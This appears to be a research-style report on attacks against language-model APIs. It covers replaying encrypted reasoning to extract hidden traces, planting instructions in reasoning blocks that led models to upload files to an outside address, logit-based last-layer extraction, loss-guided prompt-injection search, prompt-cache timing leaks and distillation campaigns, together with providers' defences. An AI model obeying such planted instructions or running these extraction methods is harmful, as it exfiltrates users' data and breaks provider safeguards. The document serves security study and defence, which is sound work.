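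All of this is good evidence that the method recovered the substance of the traces, but it does not establish that every word is right. The researchers noticed that in one recovered trace, Claude Opus 4.8 states a remembered answer to a competition problem before trying to solve it, while the official summary describes a step-by-step solution. If the recovery is accurate, customers cannot rely on the summaries to know how a model reached its answer.

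### Secrets in published logs

Developers often publish records of their AI agents' work so that others can reproduce it. Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 such records from GitHub and Hugging Face and decoded the 315,320 reasoning blocks in them. They found 367 items of personal information and 182 credentials, such as passwords and access keys.

These counts depend on labels assigned by another language model. Much of the personal information was fictional, because some of the records came from tests that give an agent an invented person's details. The items from genuine user sessions included 62 API keys, 33 passwords, 24 access tokens, 7 private keys and 30 personal email addresses. Only 0.3 percent of the blocks contained anything private, but because a record can hold many blocks, 4.9 percent of the records leaked at least one item.

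Asking an agent to remove secrets from a record before publication could make the leak worse. The agent would list the secrets in its hidden reasoning to work out what to delete, so the encrypted block contained that list even though the visible text was clean. Users could not check for this because they could not decrypt the block. The researchers recommend removing all reasoning blocks from a record before sharing it.

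An attacker can also use a published record to plant instructions. In one test, the researchers got o4-mini to reason about an instruction to back up presentations to an outside address. They then placed the block of encrypted reasoning in a conversation with GPT-5.6 Sol and asked for a script to edit a slide. The script edited the slide and uploaded the file to that address. In another test, they put a similar block near the end of a long research session, and when Claude Opus 4.7 continued the session, it uploaded a file after every change. Nothing in the visible conversation contained the instruction. The tag on the block was valid in both cases because it proves only that the provider encrypted the text. It doesn't prove that the reasoning came from the same model or conversation, or that nobody had steered it.

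### Comparison with wrap-and-decrypt

The extraction attack follows the wrap-and-decrypt attack on PKCS #11 devices closely.

| Step | PKCS #11 device | Model-access API |
|---|---|---|
| Find a key that does both jobs | The attacker creates a key that may wrap other keys and also decrypt data | The provider's own key apparently covers every account and most models already |
| Get the secret out in encrypted form | The attacker has the device wrap the target key | The attacker asks the strong model a question and receives the encrypted trace |
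| Send it back in a different role | The attacker submits the wrapped key as ordinary encrypted data | The attacker submits the trace as the weaker model's own reasoning |
| Collect the plaintext | The device decrypts the data and returns the target key | The server decrypts the trace for the weaker model, which writes it into its answer |

Both attacks use only valid calls and leave the encryption unbroken, but they differ in the last step. A PKCS #11 device has a decryption command that returns the exact key every time. A model-access API decrypts the trace only for the model, so the attacker must then get the model to repeat it, and the model may refuse, stop partway or change the wording. An attacker can check a stolen key by using it to decrypt something, but there is no equally simple test for a recovered trace.

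The repair is also less complete. A device can give each key one permanent role because exporting keys and decrypting data are separate jobs, but a reasoning model has to both read its earlier reasoning and write the answers that the customer sees. Panfilov and colleagues therefore call encrypted reasoning only "semi-hidden". Even if a block worked for only one model in one conversation, the customer could continue that conversation and ask the model to repeat its earlier reasoning.

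### The campaign of July 2026

Others were already using replay when the paper appeared. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes an effort that started in the first week of July to extract reasoning from its models. In one method, the operators copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation and asked a model in another to decrypt and transcribe it. The operators did not break the encryption or get into any database.

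Activity began at a low volume on 1 July, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. On 24 and 25 July, more than 4,000 users sent OpenAI 16,000 requests that fitted an extraction pattern. OpenAI traced related activity to a cluster of more than 15,000 users and had shut this down by 28 July. The 16,000 requests averaged fewer than four per user over the two days, so a per-account request limit would probably not have caught them.

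It is unknown how much the operators obtained. OpenAI described the attempts as "not necessarily successful", and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* notes that OpenAI gave no success rate and did not name the models involved. OpenAI attributed a core cluster of the activity to individuals associated with Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, but said it was unclear whether all the operators belonged to one group. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that OpenAI offered no technical evidence for the attribution and declined to tell him more "for security reasons". Moonshot had denied in July that it made its Kimi K3 model by distillation.

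Anthropic made a similar accusation in September. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic said Moonshot had saved Claude's encrypted reasoning and got Claude to turn it back into full traces in new sessions, which Anthropic called "cross-session replay attacks". Both accounts come from competitors of Moonshot, but independent researchers had shown that the method they describe works.

The campaign began about a month after Green's post and nearly six weeks before Panfilov and colleagues published their paper. None of these accounts establishes where the operators got the idea. But the replay that Green had reported to OpenAI and Anthropic in May still worked in early July, when Panfilov and colleagues ran their tests. An HSM designer would probably have treated the missing binding as a fault before anyone demonstrated a serious theft.

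### Binding a block to its context

Panfilov and colleagues told the providers about the attack before publishing, and by August it no longer worked. According to their post for Snyk, the providers largely fixed it by tightening their checks, for example by adding a hash of session-specific information so that a block is valid only in its own conversation and for the model that produced it. (A hash is a short value computed from data, and it changes if the data changes.) OpenAI also began checking streamed answers for signs of leaked reasoning and holding back suspicious ones. In September, the company still had to extend its protections to copies of its models that partner companies host.

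The paper's own proposal starts with the user. The provider puts an account identifier into the associated data and rejects any block that comes from a different account. This needs no stored records and prevents strangers from decoding published blocks. Binding a block to its conversation is harder, and for that the researchers propose a chain of hashes. If *τ<sub>n</sub>* is the reasoning in block *n*, the associated data of the next block includes

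$$A_{n+1} = H\big(\text{user} \,\|\, \text{session} \,\|\, H(\tau_n \,\|\, \text{salt}_2) \,\|\, \text{salt}_1\big)$$

*H* is a hash function, the bars join items together, and the salts are extra values mixed into the hash. Each block then depends on the user, the session and the block before it, so an attacker can no longer take one block and build a false conversation around it.

The researchers acknowledge that the chain does not stop an attacker who replays a whole conversation in its original order. The chain is also designed to let a customer switch to a cheaper model partway through. An attacker could therefore talk to the strong model, switch to the weaker one, and ask it for a transcript of the strong model's reasoning, unless the provider separately refuses to pass reasoning between models. The researchers suggest that providers add this restriction and train models to reject requests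 for transcripts.

Another proposed property is that the server never accepts the same block twice. Taken literally, this would break ordinary conversations, because the customer's program resends earlier blocks with every call. The server would also need to remember which blocks it had seen, which would give up the main advantage of leaving storage to the customer.

Each kind of binding removes something that customers could do before:

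| Measure | Attack it prevents | What customers lose |
|---|---|---|
| Bind the block to the user | Decoding a stranger's published blocks; planting blocks in a record that someone else continues | Continuing a colleague's or a published session with its reasoning intact |
| Bind it to the session and its history | Moving a single block into an invented conversation | Editing earlier messages, branching a conversation, or shortening a long one, unless the provider adds support for these |
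| Bind it to the model | Using a weaker model to read a stronger one's reasoning | Switching models partway through without losing the earlier reasoning |
| Store the trace on the server | Taking the encrypted trace away at all | The option of having the provider retain nothing |

A more complicated system could avoid some of these losses. To let customers shorten long conversations, the researchers suggest arranging the hashes in a tree whose root depends on every block. The provider keeps the root and can still verify the remaining blocks after a customer drops others. It can guarantee with little computation that those blocks are in the right order, but to guarantee that none is missing, it would have to recompute every later hash whenever a customer removed a block. A branched conversation would inherit the chain up to the point where it splits.

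Old blocks need a different fix, because nobody can add a user or session to a block that is already on a public website. The provider has to retire the old key and refuse everything encrypted under it, which also prevents customers from resuming long tasks they had paused. The researchers suggest accepting both formats for a fixed period and reissuing blocks to customers who can prove that the original session was theirs. The blocks in public records would remain valid until that period ends.

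A provider could avoid the problem by deleting the reasoning after each answer, as some systems already allow. The model would then have to redo any reasoning it needed from earlier turns.

OpenAI chose strict binding for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which it released in November 2026. If a customer edits an earlier message, the API discards the reasoning that followed from it, and older models with weaker safeguards cannot read the new models' traces, according to *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*, a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. OpenAI also trained the models to refuse extraction requests and used classifiers, programs that look for attacks in the input and leaked reasoning in the output.

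OpenAI tested the result internally with automated attacks that adapted to the model's responses. The average success rate for extracting reasoning from an earlier request fell from 54.0 percent against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards to 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from the current request, it fell from 22.9 to 0.9 percent. IT之家 reports that the figures combine results from six attacking models. OpenAI is also applying some of the improvements to GPT-6 Astra, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026).

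The improvement on current requests must come mostly from training and classifiers, the defences against persuasion. Binding cannot account for it, because the model is still in the conversation where the reasoning began, so no block has moved out of place. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic credits its own new classifiers with cutting the number of reasoning tokens that attackers extracted by a factor of 10 to 100.

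Both companies measured their own defences, and attackers may find methods that OpenAI's automated tests did not. Even at the measured rates, a large campaign would extract some reasoning traces. If each of the 16,000 requests that OpenAI saw in late July had been one attack on earlier reasoning, a success rate of 54 percent would have yielded 8,640 traces, and a rate of 0.2 percent would have yielded 32.

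## What numerical outputs and timing reveal

Some interfaces return numbers with the model's answer, such as the probability of each token or the loss on a training example. Each number is a measurement of the model, and a customer who chooses the inputs can combine many of them to work out something the provider withholds. Bank programmers could find a PIN this way using only yes-or-no answers. A probability with several decimal places can carry much more information than a yes or a no, so an attacker may need far fewer queries to find each unknown value.

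### Solving for a small model

By 2016 Amazon, Google, Microsoft and a company called BigML were all selling machine learning as a service. A customer uploaded data, the service trained a model on it, and other programs could then pay for predictions. One of the simplest models on offer was logistic regression, which estimates the probability that an input belongs to one of two classes, such as spam and genuine email. For an input made of *d* numbers, the model has *d* weights and a constant *β*:

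$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d + \beta)}}$$

The services returned *p* to high precision. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, pointed out that anyone can undo the formula:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d + \beta$$

Each query therefore gives one linear equation in the unknown weights. There are *d* + 1 unknowns, so *d* + 1 independent queries are enough to solve for the whole model. With two inputs, three queries will do:

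| Input (*x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>) | Probability returned | ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.5 | *β* = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.9241 | 2.5 | *w*<sub>1</sub> + *β* = 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.3775 | −0.5 | *w*<sub>2</sub> + *β* = −0.5 |

The weights are 2 and −1, and the constant is 0.5. The customer can now compute every later prediction themselves without paying. If the service rounded its probabilities to two decimal places, the same three queries would give weights of about 1.95 and −0.98, and further queries would narrow the error.

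In tests on public datasets, this took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than $0.10 at Google's prices. The number of queries depends only on the number of weights, so a larger training set does not make a model harder to copy. Tramèr and colleagues also ran attacks on the live services, against models they had trained in their own accounts. They copied a digit-recognition model on Amazon with 650 queries in 70 seconds.

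The equations for a small neural network are nonlinear, so the researchers solved them approximately by training a copy to match the returned probabilities. For a network with 2,225 unknowns, 11,125 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original on 99.96 percent of test inputs.

Returning only the predicted class makes a model harder to copy but does not prevent copying. Under this restriction, Tramèr and colleagues built copies that matched several kinds of model on more than 99 percent of inputs, though they needed up to 100 times as many queries.

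### The last layer of a language model

A large language model has billions of weights, and nobody can solve for all of them this way. Its last step is simple, though. The model first turns the text into a fairly short list of numbers, the hidden state *g*. It then multiplies this by a matrix *W*, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, to get the logits:

$$z = W g$$

The length of *g* is the model's hidden width, *h*. Some versions of Meta's LLaMA model have a hidden width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The 4,096 numbers in *g* determine all 32,000 numbers in each set of logits.

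Two groups independently discovered that this gives away part of the model. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) focuses on the attack and the defences. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) focuses more on letting customers check what a provider is serving.

A toy model with four tokens and a hidden width of 2 shows how it works. Suppose that the secret matrix is

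$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and that three prompts produce the hidden states (1, 2), (3, 1) and (2, −1). The customer sees only the logits:

| Prompt | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| C | 2 | −1 | 1 | 5 |

The third row is the second minus the first. Every later row will also be a combination of the first two, because they all come from hidden states with only two entries. The customer counts two independent rows and concludes that the hidden width is 2.

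In general, the customer puts the logits from *n* prompts side by side as the columns of a matrix *Q*. If *H* is the matrix of hidden states, then *Q = WH*, so the rank of *Q* (its number of independent columns) cannot exceed *h*. The customer adds prompts until the rank stops growing. In practice, rounding means that no column is an exact combination of the others, so both groups used singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into independent directions and measures the strength of each. The strengths fall sharply after the first *h* directions. Carlini and colleagues tested six open models whose widths were public and recovered the width to within one dimension for five of them. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has a nominal width of 768 but effectively uses only 757 dimensions at its normal precision.

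The same data reveal *W*, with one limitation. In the toy case, the customer can write the logits for prompts A and B as columns:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 \\ 2 & 1 \\ 3 & 4 \\ 0 & 5 \end{pmatrix} = W \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix on the left is *W* multiplied by an unknown invertible matrix *G*. No number of queries can determine *G*, because a model that used *WG* as its last layer and *G*<sup>−1</sup>*g* as its hidden state would give the same answers. The customer still learns every relationship between the tokens' scores. In this model, token 3 always scores the sum of tokens 1 and 2, and token 4 scores twice token 1 minus token 2. In real language models, normalisation steps restrict which *G* are possible, but Carlini and colleagues proved that some ambiguity always remains.

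Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial service that returned complete logits. Typical interfaces returned log probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let customers add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens, which was enough to recover the other logits relative to that of the most likely token. A large bias moves four unlikely tokens into the top five alongside the token that was originally most likely. Differences between log probabilities equal differences between logits, so the customer can subtract the known bias and obtain the relative logits of four more tokens with each query.

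With OpenAI's permission, the researchers tried this on five of its models in early 2024:

| Model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

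OpenAI confirmed all five widths and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The researchers extracted the complete matrix only for ada and babbage, then deleted the data. After they allowed for the unknown *G*, the typical error in a recovered weight was below 0.001.

Finlayson and colleagues had no such confirmation. They collected nearly 6,000 outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo and saw the strengths drop between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, since designers usually choose powers of two and corrupted outputs could only push the estimate up. From that they inferred about 7 billion active parameters, because most known models of that width are about that size. Both guesses are plausible, but the parameter estimate depends on the guessed width being right.

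According to Carlini and colleagues, this was the first time anyone had extracted precise information about the weights of a deployed commercial language model. They saw no immediate practical consequence of knowing the last layer and no obvious way to reach the layer beneath it. In a 7-billion-parameter model with a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000, the last layer would have about 410 million weights, or roughly 6 percent of the total.

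The set of possible outputs also works as a signature of the model. Finlayson and colleagues could match a single complete output to the exact training checkpoint among several versions of the same open model. If a provider's logits change but the signature does not, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. A customer could also catch a company passing off someone else's open model as its own. For these reasons, the researchers preferred to call the leak a feature and recommended no change to existing interfaces.

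### What providers changed

OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues warned them. The simplest fix is to remove the bias option, and Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover complete outputs without it. But developers use the option to block unwanted words or force answers into a fixed format. A list of forbidden tokens would preserve some of those uses and still stop the attack.

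A milder fix is to refuse any request that uses both the bias and the log probabilities. Carlini and colleagues estimated that this makes the attack about ten times more expensive but doesn't prevent it. A customer can raise the bias on a token until the model starts to choose it, and the bias needed reveals the token's score, or logit. Their best method of this kind took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 when log probabilities were available.

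Finlayson and colleagues thought that OpenAI was relying on this inefficiency, and warned that the inefficiency might not last. Once someone has found the set of possible outputs, a few scores determine all the rest, as tokens 1 and 2 did in the toy model. They estimated that getting a complete output from a model like gpt-3.5-turbo would then take about 800 calls instead of 20,000. One customer could do the expensive work of finding the set and publish it for everyone else.

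Attackers can again get around query limits by using multiple accounts. To prevent this, the provider would have to count queries about the same prompt across all its customers, and keeping those records raises privacy concerns. It could also add random noise to the logits, which would reduce quality somewhat, or disguise the model's width. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 dimensions wide by adding spare dimensions filled with noise.

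OpenAI's documentation still lists both the bias and log probabilities for up to 20 candidates. Whether this allows the original attack depends on when the service applies the bias. If it does so after computing the reported probabilities, the bias cannot bring a token into the list, and the customer learns nothing new. If it applies the bias first, 20 candidates would give 19 scores per query instead of four. *Fun-tuning* (Labunets, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) named Cohere and GooseAI as providers that returned log probabilities for the whole vocabulary, which would expose the last layer without any bias.

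Log probabilities can also leak the input. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. The top logits revealed image details unrelated to the question, in some cases as much as direct projections of the model's internal state did. This matters when an application adds private material to the request and passes the numbers on to its users, but it is harmless when the customer supplied the image. Other researchers have reconstructed hidden prompts from complete sets of token probabilities, and Finlayson and colleagues note that their method makes such attacks cheaper.

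### Extracting whole networks

Cryptographers have recovered entire networks, but only small ones. Most of their attacks depend on an operation called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Consider a network with one input and one neuron:

$$f(x) = 3 \cdot \max(0,\ 2x - 4)$$

The output is zero until *x* reaches 2, and then rises by 6 for each unit of *x*. An attacker who queries many nearby inputs can find this bend, measure the slope, and write down 6 · max(0, *x* − 2). This is the same function, although its weights differ from the originals. In a larger network, each neuron creates its own bend. The attacker can recover the neuron's weights, up to a scale factor, by measuring how the slope along each input changes across the bend. After recovering the first layer, the attacker can account for its effect and look for the bends that the second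 layer produces.

Returning only the predicted class makes this harder, because the attacker no longer sees any slopes. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) presented the first attack that in theory recovers an equivalent network from class labels alone. It took several hours on a single processor core for a network with 100,000 parameters. A month later, *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024), by a group including Carlini and Adi Shamir, presented an attack whose work grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size, which would make deep networks feasible targets.

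Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, disputed this. Some neurons are active for almost every input, so the attacker rarely sees them switch off, and the chance of seeing it falls exponentially as the network gets deeper. A single such neuron can block the attack. Ito and colleagues proposed a workaround that uses information from more than one layer.

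Work in 2026 has made the attacks faster and relaxed their assumptions. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) reports an attack several orders of magnitude faster than the one by Carlini, Shamir and their co-authors. It was tested on simple fully connected networks and a version of LeNet-5, a small image classifier from the 1990s. In September, *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) addressed the full attack from labels alone. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) addressed attacks in which the attacker doesn't know how the network's layers are arranged.

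Carlini and colleagues gave five reasons why attacks of this type don't work on commercial language models. A language model takes tokens as input, so an attacker can't change the input by a tiny amount to locate a bend. Most language models replace ReLU with smoother operations that don't produce sharp bends. Language models contain other components, such as attention and normalisation, that the attacks can't handle. The models' outputs have limited precision, and the models are also much larger. A model with 7 billion parameters is 70,000 times the size of the network that Chen and colleagues extracted in several hours.

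Some of these barriers may weaken. A paper at CRYPTO in August 2026 covered extracting networks that use operations other than ReLU. But progress on one barrier doesn't remove the others, and the discrete input looks especially hard to overcome because the method begins with small changes to the input. For now, distillation is the more practical way to copy a frontier model.

### The training loss as an oracle

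The loss from a fine-tuning job can reveal log probabilities that the provider withholds. Labunets and colleagues studied the loss that Google reported for its Gemini models. For a prompt *X* and a desired reply *Y*, they concluded that it fitted a simple formula:

$$\text{loss}(X, Y) = K(X) - \log P(Y \mid X)$$

*K(X)* is an unknown amount that depends only on the prompt. The rest of the loss is the log probability of the reply *Y*, which Google's ordinary Gemini interface did not return. The customer chooses *Y*, so the loss gives the probability of any reply, including one that the model would almost never produce unprompted.

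Fine-tuning normally changes the model, which would spoil repeated measurements. The researchers avoided this by requesting changes so small that the reported loss effectively described the original model. This let them use the training job purely as an oracle.

They used it to improve prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a document, web page or email to make a model that reads it obey the attacker instead of the user. The attacker surrounds the instruction with extra tokens and tests many variations. If the loss for the desired reply falls from 5.3 to 3.0 and *K* stays the same, the new version makes that reply about ten times more likely. The attacker keeps the better version and repeats. *K* varies a little between prompts, which probably explains why the loss was a noisy guide for short replies but a nearly perfect one for long replies.

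The researchers took 40 examples from PurpleLlama, a public set of prompt injections published by Meta. To find out how much the loss contributed, they also ran the same search with random numbers in place of the losses:

| Share of prompt injections that worked | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original injections | 27.5% | 42.5% |
| Search guided by random numbers | 43.8% | 61.3% |
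| Search guided by the loss | 65.3% | 82.0% |

Even unguided search helped, partly because the researchers kept the best version found at any stage for each example. Guidance from the loss accounts for the remaining gain of about 21 percentage points on each model. Success also varied by task, and injections that tried to send the user to a fake password page worked in only about 10 to 20 percent of cases.

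The attack was cheap but slow. Google charged nothing for the training jobs, and all the experiments together cost less than $10, but one example took about 15 hours on Gemini 1.0 Pro and 60 on Gemini 1.5 Flash. The injections often worked on other Gemini models too. On Gemini 2.0 Flash, however, injections developed with the loss did no better than those from the random search, so their success there is not evidence of a leak.

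Labunets and colleagues reported the problem to Google in November 2024, and Google restricted the interface in early April 2025. It stopped customers from requesting training steps so small that they leave the model almost unchanged. It also set a minimum number of examples per batch, so that each reported loss averages several examples. An average of 4 could come from losses of 2 and 6 or from 3 and 5, and the customer can't tell which example had the lower loss. Google's statement included no test results.

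The service also shuffled the losses before returning them, but this offered little protection because it used the same shuffle for every job of a given size. The researchers could work out the order once and reuse it. A fresh random order for each job would be harder to undo, though it would hide nothing in a job with a single example.

All of these restrictions affect honest customers, who adjust the same options to train better models and watch the loss to see whether training is working. Scanning the training data for harmful content would not help much, since a prompt injection can look like ordinary text. The researchers also thought the fine-tuning jobs themselves were indistinguishable from normal ones. OpenAI plans to close self-serve fine-tuning, which will end this route for its customers.

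### Shared prompt caches

Response times can also reveal what other customers have sent. When a model reads a prompt, it computes intermediate results for every token. Many providers store these results for a while in a prompt cache. The service reuses them only when a new prompt begins with exactly the same tokens, and it then starts its reply sooner.

If all customers share one cache, a fast reply can show that somebody else recently sent the same text. For example, an attacker with a copy of a confidential draft contract could try to find out whether a rival firm is working on it by submitting the contract to the service the rival uses and timing the response. The leak breaks the isolation between customers, even though neither has sent an improper request.

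*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. The researchers sent a long prompt of random letters from one account, then sent a prompt with the same beginning from another account and measured the delay before the first token. They compared these delays with those for completely new prompts. Without a shared cache, the two sets of delays should differ only by chance. The researchers reported a cache only when a difference at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance less than once in 100 million tests.

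They detected caching at eight providers. At seven of these, different customers shared a cache:

| Sharing detected | Services |
|---|---|
| Among all customers | Azure and OpenAI (text-embedding-3-small); Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, Perplexity and Replicate (Llama models) |
| Only within one organisation | Anthropic (Claude 3 Haiku); OpenAI (GPT-4o mini) |

An embedding model, such as text-embedding-3-small, turns text into a list of numbers that programs can use for search. Gu and colleagues did not count cache sharing within organisations as a vulnerability, because Anthropic and OpenAI had documented it. The timing test can miss a cache, as it did with DeepSeek, which openly used one but showed no detectable difference in response times. The researchers used the token counts DeepSeek returned to confirm that it kept each user's cache separate.

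In practice, an attacker could learn only a limited amount. The attacker must already know, or guess exactly, how the other customer's text begins. Detection was most reliable when the matching text was about a thousand tokens or longer, and was no better than chance for very short prompts. Gu and colleagues also tried to recover unknown prompts one token at a time, but they could not reliably detect a single extra matching token. Repeating the measurement didn't help, because the attacker's first attempt puts the guessed text into the cache, and any later fast reply may come from that copy. A programmer can repeat the same PIN query to an HSM as often as they like, whereas an attacker may get only one clean measurement from a shared cache. The researchers thought that a known form with a few private blanks might be an easier target.

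OpenAI's cache reused results when only the beginning of an input matched, which is possible only if the model processes each token without looking at later ones. Gu and colleagues concluded that text-embedding-3-small has this design, known as decoder-only, which OpenAI had not disclosed.

The main fix is to give each customer a separate cache. Gu and colleagues expected this to slow responses only slightly, since different customers seldom send long prompts with identical beginnings. They reported the problem to the affected providers in October 2024, and at least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation. OpenAI fixed its embedding service before the paper came out. Separate caches don't hide the model's design, because a customer can still test prompts against earlier ones from the same account. To hide the design too, a provider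 could delay fast replies until they take as long as slow ones. The provider would still save computation, but its customers would lose the faster responses.

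## Copying capabilities by training on outputs

Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of another model, the teacher. It lets a customer copy much of what the teacher does without learning any of its weights. Developers often distil models openly. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, gives the example of Black Forest Labs, which distilled its premium image generator into smaller versions. It also notes that OpenAI offers its business customers tools for distillation. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, distinguishes authorised from adversarial distillation. The difference is whether the teacher's owner agreed, and a single API call looks the same in both cases.

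### How a student learns from a teacher

The attacker sends the teacher many prompts, stores the replies, and trains the student to make those replies more likely. This training uses the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss, with the teacher's replies in place of answers written by people. If the student gives the teacher's next token a probability of 0.2, the loss on that token is 1.61. When training raises the probability to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.11.

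A student improves most on the kinds of prompt in its training data, so an attacker who wants coding ability asks the teacher coding questions. A strong teacher can also provide tasks and a way to score attempts for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score.

| What the attacker collects | How the student learns from it |
|---|---|
| Answers, including code and tool calls | It imitates them |
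| Reasoning traces | It imitates the steps as well as the answer |
| Grades that the teacher gives to other answers | Reinforcement learning uses them as scores |
| Tasks that the teacher invents | The student practises on them |

Training on a teacher model's outputs copies its behaviour but not its parameters, so the student can give similar answers with fewer weights and a different architecture. The student improves gradually rather than acquiring the teacher's capabilities all at once, and it may become good at coding while staying poor at everything else.

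Limits designed to protect weights do little to prevent copying through outputs. The smallest campaign that Anthropic has described involved about 150,000 exchanges. If each reply were 1,000 tokens long, at about four bytes per token, the replies would total 0.6 gigabytes, which is less than the one gigabyte a month that RAND suggested allowing each approved researcher.

Attacks on HSMs can, in principle, be fully prevented, because honest users never need to see the key. A bank needs its PINs checked, and a well-designed device can check them without revealing how it computes them. A model's customers can similarly do without its hidden reasoning, but they need the answers they pay for, and those answers can be used to train a copy. Only refusing to answer would prevent this completely, so a provider's other defences can at most make copying slower, more expensive or less effective.

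### The campaigns that Anthropic reported

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of copying Claude. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of nearly 700 per account.

| Company | Exchanges | What it sought, according to Anthropic | Main clues to who was responsible |
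|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning; grades based on scoring guides; censorship-safe answers to politically sensitive questions | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Multi-step reasoning with tools; coding and data analysis; computer use; computer vision | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Multi-step coding; use and coordination of tools | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched its public product plans |

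Some of DeepSeek's prompts gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to imagine and write out the reasoning behind it. This produces a plausible reasoning trace without extracting the hidden one. Moonshot later tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's own traces. Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

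Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. The developers got around this by buying from proxy services, which resell access to Claude and other American models. These services spread their requests over many accounts, both with Anthropic and with cloud companies that offer Claude, and replace any account that a provider bans. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with other customers' requests.

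Most of these requests would look harmless individually. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full, which an honest customer might also send. Anthropic became suspicious because variations of such prompts, all aimed at the same narrow skill, arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

More accusations followed in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026 and lists distillation as one of seven kinds of misuse. All but one of the cases involved the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The exception was a distillation case involving a model of the Fable or Mythos class.

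In October, Anthropic said that Z.ai (Zhipu) had also tried to distil Claude while developing GLM-5.3. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, a US government centre had rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks. Anthropic also said that someone had routed questions meant for Moonshot's Kimi models to Claude. If so, some Kimi users were receiving Claude's answers, and whoever routed the questions could have collected real users' questions along with Claude's replies.

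### How strong the evidence is

These accounts rely largely on the providers' own statements. Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in naming the three companies in February, and it listed IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure among its evidence. It did not publish the records, so outsiders cannot check whether the metadata identifies particular employees. It also said that, in some cases, industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms, which would be stronger evidence if those partners published their observations.

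OpenAI had made a similar accusation eleven days earlier. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) describes a memo in which OpenAI told US lawmakers that DeepSeek was using "obfuscated methods" to get around OpenAI's defences. It based this claim partly on accounts it associated with DeepSeek employees. Similar reports from two companies are stronger evidence than a report from one, but both companies compete with DeepSeek. Anthropic also used its February post to argue for export controls on advanced chips, which would hold back the companies it was accusing.

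The accused companies have said little that would show whether the accusations are true. In July, Moonshot denied making Kimi K3 by distillation. Z.ai did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the October accusation, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

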